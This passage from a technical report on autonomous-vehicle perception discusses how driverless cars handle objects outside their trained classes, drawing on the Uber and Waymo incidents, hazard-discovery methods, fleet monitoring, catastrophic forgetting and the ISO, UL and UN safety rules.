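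A separately developed system can also provide redundancy, even if it uses classes. The car in Tempe came from the factory with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

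After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, and left Volvo's system on. These changes would help if another pedestrian were misclassified, but it is less clear that they would help with a mattress, which is also outside Volvo's listed classes.

### Asking a remote model

A vehicle can also query a larger model on a remote server. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and tests it in CARLA. A small detector on the vehicle gives every object a confidence score, and any object that scores below 0.8 counts as possibly unknown. The researchers chose this threshold because it gave the highest sum of two recalls on a validation set: the share of known objects the detector accepts (0.83) and the share of unknown objects it flags (0.71). A higher threshold would flag more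 unknown objects but also more known ones.

On a separate test set with six other kinds of unknown object, recall was 0.89 for known objects and 0.61 for unknown ones. These figures are a better guide to new objects because the researchers did not use this test set to set the threshold. If 3% of objects on a road are outside the taxonomy, then out of 1,000 objects the detector would flag about 18 unknown ones and 107 known ones, and would miss 12 unknown ones. Sending every flagged object to the server would mostly waste time, since most of them would be known.

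The system therefore first checks whether an answer would change the vehicle's route. A simulation generates several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data and plans a route through each. The expected planning gain is the average saving compared with the cautious plan the vehicle would otherwise follow:

gain = average of (cost of cautious plan − cost of plan in the clarified scene) / cost of cautious plan

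Suppose the cautious plan scores 100, where lower is better, and two equally likely versions of the scene allow plans scoring 80 and 100. The expected gain is then 10%. The system subtracts penalties for using the remote model and for the expected delay, and proceeds only if enough gain is left.

The answer must also arrive in time. A vehicle travelling at 6 metres per second reaches an obstacle 18 metres ahead in three seconds, so it can wait for a reply predicted to take two seconds but not four. Chen and colleagues do not give a measured reply time for the remote model, so it is hard to judge how often a real vehicle could use it.

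While the vehicle waits for the remote model's reply, it keeps driving on its own perception. The reply can recommend keeping the lane or moving left or right, but the onboard planner still controls steering and speed and checks for collisions. The vehicle ignores replies that arrive too late or recommend an impossible route.

In an earlier version of the system, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Collaborative Planning with Large Vision Model Guided Control*, made the safety margin depend on confidence:

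margin = 0.3 m + (1 − confidence) × 3.0 m

An object with a confidence of 0.9 gets a margin of 0.6 metres, and one with 0.4 gets 2.1 metres. The 2026 design bases the margin on uncertainty about the object's position instead. This wastes less space, but an unknown object whose position is well measured may get little extra room, even though nobody knows how it will move.

In a test with four unknown objects, including traffic cones and a rubbish bin, the vehicle finished a 110-metre route in 22.4 seconds when it called the remote model selectively. It took 24.1 seconds when it called the model every five seconds and 25.9 seconds without it. The selective system made two calls, and the fixed schedule made four. In slower tests with one unknown object, the fixed schedule was slightly faster (44.0 against 44.9 seconds). With two, the selective system was about two seconds faster, and its success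 rate was more than six percentage points higher.

These results mainly show that remote help can let a cautious vehicle drive faster. The gain formula identifies cases where the vehicle is too cautious, but not those where a confident false label has made it not cautious enough. The 39% of unknown objects in the test set that were classified as known would not trigger a request on their own. The researchers also trained the remote detector on all 49 kinds of object in their data, including those unknown to the vehicle. A kind of object that neither model was trained on would be a harder test.

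### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

The same problems appear in commercial fleets. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless taxis after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) counts 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. This leaves open whether a class was missing, the detector overlooked a thin chain, or the planner misjudged an object the detector had found. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by the end of 2024, before it filed the recall.

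Some hazards are not objects in the ordinary sense. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo vehicle that came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross in April 2026. An object detector has nothing to put a box around there, and an occupancy map may represent the water as a flat, empty surface. A vehicle would need a separate estimate of whether it can drive on the surface ahead.

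In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One came after vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a vehicle had followed an officer's directions, and that a collision occurred after something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

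Cones and police officers are not unknown objects, so a better unknown output would probably not have prevented these incidents. The published account suggests but does not establish that the vehicle stopped obeying the officer because it could no longer see him or her. If so, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already gathered. Waymo completed a software update for hand signals on 6 November. It had no remedy yet for the closed lanes, and after California barred its vehicles from the state's freeways, it stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

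## Finding new kinds of object and extending the model

Cautious driving can get one vehicle past an unknown object, but it does not prepare the next vehicle. The domain analysis that Gansch and Adee prescribe for a missing class starts before release, with what people already know about the roads, and must continue while the vehicles are in service because the roads change. Adee gives delivery robots as an example of new road users that may need to be added to the description of an operational design domain.

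### Searching before release

An ontology, a structured description of the kinds of thing in a domain and how they relate, helps engineers search more thoroughly than writing down whatever comes to mind. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) sorts a vehicle's surroundings into six layers: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. For each entry, engineers consider whether its presence, behaviour or interaction with something else could cause trouble. The entry "tractor" might lead them to consider a tractor that loses hay in front of the vehicle.

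Accident records and local knowledge can fill gaps in such a scheme. Zhu distinguishes conditions that occur daily, conditions known through news or manufacturers' safety reports, and conditions that nobody has met yet. Engineers can also use police records, road crews' logs of debris and interviews with local drivers. Local drivers would probably have named kangaroos in Australia and motorised tricycles in many Asian cities.

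UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also supplies lists. Each clause comes with "prompt elements" for engineers to consider, according to *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, an article by Mobility Engineering. The standard itself, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes these lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever matters in their own operating domain.

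A list names things but doesn't show how they could mislead a vehicle. Zhu's method for finding that out has three steps:

1. Engineers describe a short driving scene by the manoeuvres the vehicle should perform and the objects around it.
2. They combine each manoeuvre with guide words such as "too late", "too little" and "falsified" to derive dangerous alternatives.
3. For each dangerous alternative, they go through every object and every stage of the software and consider whether the one could make the other fail in that way.

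In one scene, a cyclist has stopped at the edge of the lane and the vehicle should drive past at a steady speed. Under "Falsified", the vehicle stops unnecessarily instead. The experts then found several possible causes, including a cyclist of unusual shape, a cyclist touching a bicycle rack so that the software merges the two, and a hand gesture that makes the cyclist seem about to pull out.

Sixteen developers and test engineers tried the method in four workshops, using ten scenes from 192 minutes of ordinary driving in Hamburg. They found 122 difficult conditions, only 15 of which appeared in more than one scene. So many single sightings suggest, by the reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate, that further scenes would keep adding new conditions. But the 122 conditions fell into eight broad groups that recurred across scenes, so the search may have covered the types of difficulty more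 fully than the individual cases.

Most of these conditions were not new kinds of object. The largest group, 29 entries, concerned an object's features or state, such as a parked car with an open door. The scenes came from a single city, so an animal or vehicle never seen there could enter the catalogue only if an expert imagined it. Zhu accepts that nobody can prove such a catalogue complete and suggests judging it by how much of the operating domain the scenes cover. One participant found it "sometimes difficult" to tell when a scene was finished.

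### Scenes that the network explains badly

Recorded drives can expose conditions that experts did not think of. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues use a Bayesian network to pick out scenes for experts to examine. They first presented the method in 2021.

Their network had seven variables. Experts assumed that a lidar system is more likely to miss a vehicle when something hides it, part of it is outside the field of view, or there are reflections. Weather affected the reflections through the state of the road and the light. The recordings came from a car with four lidars on its roof, mostly on European motorways. The researchers used a random 80% of the data to fill in the network's tables and kept the rest for testing.

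For each object in the test data, the method calculates how unusual the outcome was. Imagine 1,000 training objects in plain view, of which the system missed 20. The network then gives a miss in plain view a probability of 2%. If the system misses another such object in the test data, the method counts the training objects whose outcome was at least as improbable:

p = (20 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 0.021

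This is the upper end of the range the method calculates, and because it is below the chosen limit of 5%, the miss counts as rare. The method then selects scenes in which more than 5% of the objects had rare outcomes, so one such miss is enough to select a scene with ten vehicles.

On average, the method selected 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. For the network's "missed object" variable, the experts looked at 62 scenes. They saw a possible cause in 33 and attributed the other 29 to chance. They proposed dense traffic 20 times, vehicle dimensions 20 times, annotation errors eight times and cars carried on a trailer five times.

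Adee and colleagues then added some of the proposed causes to the network, filled in its tables again and repeated the test. A useful addition should reduce the number of scenes that the network explains badly:

| Change to the network | Change in selected scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of an object is hidden | −49.5% | accepted |
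| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
| Motorway or city affects missed objects | −4.2% | inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving affects missed objects | +29.0% | rejected |
| Remove "partly outside the field of view" | +0.5% | inconclusive |

The experts wanted more data on city driving, which supplied only 863 of about 200,500 data points. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the dataset as about 20,000.)

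The accepted change adds dense traffic as a new condition, since it consists of vehicles the system can already recognise. Cars on a trailer come closer to a new kind of object. A detector trained on separate cars may not be able to tell whether to report one vehicle or several, and the cars are well above the road. But the recordings had no label for cars on trailers, so Adee and colleagues could not retest this cause. Most new kinds of object will present the same problem, because a team needs labelled examples to check whether adding the kind improves the model.

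The method works best when the training data contain no examples of the rare scenes, as Adee and colleagues point out. A random split does not ensure this. If deer appear in both parts of the data, the tables already include the misses they cause, and another missed deer looks less surprising. The test also covered only missed objects, so a kangaroo that the system confidently labelled "pedestrian" would not have stood out. Even the traffic result may reflect some other cause that is correlated with density but missing from the network.

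### Records from vehicles in service

After release, developers can collect examples from many more roads. They can record unknown outputs, occupied regions where the detector finds no object, disagreements between sensors, and objects whose label keeps changing, as the pedestrian's did in Tempe. Sudden braking and human operator interventions can reveal objects that caused none of these signals.

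Reviewers need a random sample to find objects that the model has confidently mislabelled, so the vehicle must also save some recordings in which nothing seemed wrong. If one in 1,000 objects labelled "pedestrian" is really something else, reviewers have to check about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

A fleet soon produces too many reports of unknown objects for people to review individually. If 1,000 vehicles each drive 200 km a day and produce one false report per kilometre, reviewers would receive 200,000 false reports daily. At ten seconds per report, checking them would take about 70 people working full time. If software sorts the reports into 500 groups of similar objects and people check ten from each, two reviewers are enough.

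Grouping reports by the classifier's features can hide the objects the team is looking for. If those features do not separate dogs from cats, both would end up in the same group. The team can also divide the reports by size, speed, location and the features of a more broadly trained network. Reviewers should name what they see in their own words.

Cleaning the data can remove unknown objects too. Zhu describes a pipeline that reconstructs scenes for simulation from recordings made by a Volkswagen test fleet in Hamburg. In each recording, a safety driver had taken over from the automated system. The pipeline estimates every object's size from the moments when the vehicle had the best view of it, discards objects that did not affect the driving task, and removes false detections. In one left turn, this reduced 163 recorded objects to the three that mattered: two cyclists and a following vehicle.

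That helps greatly in reproducing a failure, but the pipeline also uses speed, size and position to assign each object a class. It treats a very short appearance or an implausible change of speed as a sign of a false detection. A hopping animal, or a mattress falling from a lorry, might show both. A team looking for new kinds of object should therefore keep the raw recordings and have people examine a sample of what the pipeline discards.

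### Deciding what a group of reports means

Once reviewers have examined a group, they need agreed criteria for what to do with it. The following scheme covers the main cases:

| Verdict | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Variant of a known class | the written definition covers it, and it calls for the same driving behaviour | add examples to that class |
| New class | no definition covers it, it recurs, and the vehicle should treat it differently | extend the taxonomy and the model |
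| Sensor artefact | independent sensors find nothing there, or it keeps the same position relative to the vehicle | repair the sensor or correct the software |
| Reason to restrict the operating domain | the vehicle cannot handle it safely yet, and it is confined to certain places or times | exclude those places or times |
| Still unknown | it is too rare to learn, or general caution is enough | keep the examples for testing |

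Wheelchair users count as pedestrians under a broad definition. If they move differently enough to need their own predictions, the designers can create a subclass for them without changing the general definition.

Artefacts can be hard to recognise. A smear on a lens can be distinguished from a real obstacle because it moves with the vehicle instead of staying in one place on the map. But some artefacts depend on the place. Zhu's experts judged that a steep slope can make a radar detect objects that do not exist. Every vehicle in the fleet might then report the same false object at the same spot, so someone has to look at the camera images or visit the spot before dismissing the reports.

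Whether a kind of object is common enough for its own class depends partly on the size of the fleet. At 20 objects per kilometre, the 1,000 vehicles pass 4 million objects a day. If one object in 10,000 is of a particular kind, the fleet would meet that kind about 400 times a day and could collect 1,000 examples in two and a half days. If only one in 10 million is, collecting 1,000 examples would take almost seven years. A kind that rare should normally stay under "unknown", unless it is so dangerous that the team stages examples on a test track or simulates them.

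A frequently seen object merits its own class only if the label would change how the vehicle drives. Mattresses, ladders and fallen branches may all call for the same response, which is to avoid a solid object of the measured size, so separate labels would only give the detector more chances to misclassify them. Electric scooters merit a class because a rider who looks like a pedestrian can move at the speed of a bicycle.

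Restricting the operating domain is often the quickest remedy, but the system may still encounter what was excluded. Under UL 4600, developers who exclude something also have to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow may still meet an unforecast snow shower, so its developers must show that it can stop safely and that such stops will be rare enough. A team that avoids districts with many electric scooters still has to plan for one that turns up elsewhere.

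### Adding electric scooters to the network

Suppose reviewers decide that electric scooters need their own class. In Gansch and Adee's example, one object in ten was unknown. If 40% of those were scooters, the designers divide the 0.1 into 0.04 for scooters and 0.06 for everything still unknown. They also add a row for scooters as true objects and a column for the new label:

| True object | Share of objects | Label car | Label pedestrian | Label scooter | Undivided | None |
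|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| scooter | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| unknown | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The scooter row and the 0.01 for pedestrians labelled as scooters are invented for illustration. The bottom row assigns the 0.1 missing from the printed table to the undivided column, which now covers all three known labels. The classifier answers "none" for 5% of scooters, so:

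P(none) = 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.0845

P(unknown | none) = (0.06 × 0.7) / 0.0845 = 0.50

Before the extension, P(none) was 0.1105 and the probability that a "none" came from an unknown object was 63%. In 10,000 objects, the number of "none" answers falls from 1,105 to 845, because the classifier now answers "none" for 20 of the 400 scooters, down from 280. A "none" is also less likely to come from an unknown object than before, because fewer objects are unknown.

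The unknown state now covers fewer objects, but the designers still need it. Without it, they would expect "none" for 4.5% of objects but observe it for 8.5% on the road. They would again blame the difference on the classifier failing to recognise cars, pedestrians and scooters.

The 50% assumes that the remaining unknown objects behave like the old mixture, which may be wrong. The old classifier gave a known label to 300 of every 1,000 unknown objects. If all 300 were scooters, it answered "none" for everything else in the mixture, and the new figure rises to 59%. If none of them were scooters, it answered "none" for only half of the rest, and the figure falls to 41%. In that case the new class has not reduced the number of unknown objects with false labels. The team can find out which case applies by counting the labels the old classifier gave to scooters in the recordings.

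A new label also brings new errors for old classes. The table has 1% of pedestrians labelled "scooter". Because pedestrians are far more common than scooters, they account for 8% of all "scooter" labels, if we leave the undivided column aside:

0.30 × 0.01 / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.85) = 0.08

If scooters were only a tenth as common, with the same error rates, the share would be 47%. A rare class that resembles a common one can therefore make the output less reliable, which is another reason to leave some rare kinds under "unknown".

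### Old labels and old tests

Adding a row to the network takes minutes, but the row describes a classifier that someone still has to build. In the training data from before the change, labellers marked some scooter riders as "pedestrian" and left others unmarked. If the old data contain 10,000 riders labelled "pedestrian" and the team adds 2,000 labelled "scooter", the classifier receives five times as many wrongly labelled riders as correctly labelled ones.

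To find scooter riders without searching the whole archive by hand, the team can select "pedestrians" who moved faster than a person normally runs, add candidates proposed by an early version of the new classifier, and have people confirm them. This will miss scooter riders who were standing still, so the team also needs to check a random sample.

The test data need the same correction. If 400 of 10,000 test objects are scooters still labelled "pedestrian", a classifier that correctly identifies 340 of them as scooters is marked wrong on all 340. Its measured accuracy is then 3.4 percentage points too low, and an engineer who trusted that figure might reject the better classifier.

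Several other parts of the system depend on the list of classes:

- Motion prediction needs typical speeds and paths for scooters, including sudden moves between pavement and road.
- Planning needs a suitable passing distance, and simulations need scooters that behave realistically.
- The frequency estimates need a recount, because scooters no longer belong to the unknown share.
- The safety case, which is the developers' argument that the vehicle is safe enough, needs new evidence for scooters and a revised estimate of the remaining unknown risk.

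The team must also repeat the tests for cars and pedestrians, since the new classifier may treat them differently.

### How a network forgets

If developers train an existing network only on images of the new class, it can lose its ability to recognise the old classes, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the classes share many of the network's weights, and training changes those weights to reduce errors on the current images, even if errors on the old classes increase.

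A single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an upright human shape, with a strength of 1, adds to the score for "pedestrian" through a weight of 2. The network sees a scooter rider and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7, although the correct value for this image is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training changes the weight to:

2 − 0.1 × (0.7 − 0) × 1 = 1.93

More scooter images lower the weight further. Images of pedestrians would raise it again, but this training set contains none, so the network gradually learns to treat an upright human shape as evidence against "pedestrian".

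Training a detector on new classes can drastically reduce its accuracy on the old ones. When Joseph and colleagues introduced open-world detection in 2021, they trained an ordinary detector on 20 classes and then on 20 others. Its mean average precision on the first 20 fell from about 56 to about 4. Further training on a small, balanced set of examples from all 40 classes brought it back to about 51. In the comparison published with OW-DETR in 2022, the score of a newer type of detector fell from about 60 to below 5 and recovered to above 50.

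Replaying stored examples thus prevents most of the loss, but a drop of five points on cars and pedestrians would still be a lot to accept in order to recognise scooters. Another method, distillation, penalises the new network when its outputs for the old classes differ from those of the old network. The old network labelled many scooter riders "pedestrian", so distillation can preserve this error unless the team leaves those images out.

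A vehicle developer who has kept the earlier data can avoid most of these problems by retraining the network on all the data, with corrected labels. The network then learns scooters and pedestrians together, though this takes more computing time and the results for old classes can still change. Incremental training makes more sense when the old data are no longer available or a correction is urgent.

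Extending the model can also change which objects it reports as unknown. A network that has learned scooters may label skateboards or small delivery robots as scooters, where it used to report them as unknown. After learning more classes, the open-world detector DEUS found only about half as large a share of the unknown objects in aerial images as before. The set of unknown classes had also changed, so forgetting may not explain the drop. Even so, a team should measure detection of unknown objects again after every extension.

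### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A vehicle mistaking scooters for pedestrians is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. Once developers discover the mistake, the scenario is known, and an effective correction makes it safe.

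Developers must show that the risk from hazardous scenarios that remain unknown meets a criterion they set in advance. According to Adee, suitable evidence includes tests with random inputs and tests of unusual cases with the whole vehicle.

The work continues after release. According to ISO, maintaining safety requires some activities during operation, and the relevant clause covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the problems found. The introduction to ISO's 2021 draft gave monitoring incidents in the field as an example of such an activity.

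Adee criticises the standard for lacking a loop that brings conditions discovered in testing back into the safety analysis. The criticism is fair for rarely updated analyses such as fault trees. But the standard has a section on updating the information used for specification and design, so a team that follows it can change the vehicle in response to a discovery. Adee's network adds a way to record the discovery in the analysis itself and check whether the revised model explains the data better. Erz's thesis, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2026), addresses the same gap by extending the safety process through operation and maintenance to the end of a vehicle's life.

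UL 4600 is more explicit about new kinds of object. Its scope includes changes in object types and their behaviour over the life of a vehicle, and the collection of data in the field. Developers have to consider these changes in their safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the safety case needs supporting evidence and applies to a particular use in a particular environment. A vehicle does not have to provide full service in every situation, so it may stop for an object it cannot identify if the developers can show that stopping is acceptably safe. UL also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient to show that a vehicle is safe.

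### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation has moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two regulations for fully autonomous vehicles: a Global Technical Regulation and a separate regulation for approving vehicles, number 185. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such vehicles. They take effect in January 2027.

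UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of an automated driving system. They must also continuously monitor and report its performance, so that authorities can assess how the vehicles perform on real roads. The summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds a safety case and testing in simulation, on a track and on public roads.

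According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This approach suits unknown objects because an authority cannot write a test for something nobody has thought of, but it leaves a great deal to the manufacturer. Monitoring will reveal a new kind of object only if the vehicles record the right events and someone examines them. For example, a manufacturer that counted only collisions might not notice electric scooters until its vehicles had hit some.

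According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a common taxonomy for describing operating domains among the UN working group's future topics, along with further work on monitoring. A common taxonomy would make it easier to compare what manufacturers have included and excluded, but it would need regular revision for the same reasons as a classifier's list of classes.

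Regulators may already need to extend their own list of vehicle categories. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a review of existing vehicle rules in which experts had submitted 92 proposed amendments by June 2026. The experts concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need to be considered as new categories.
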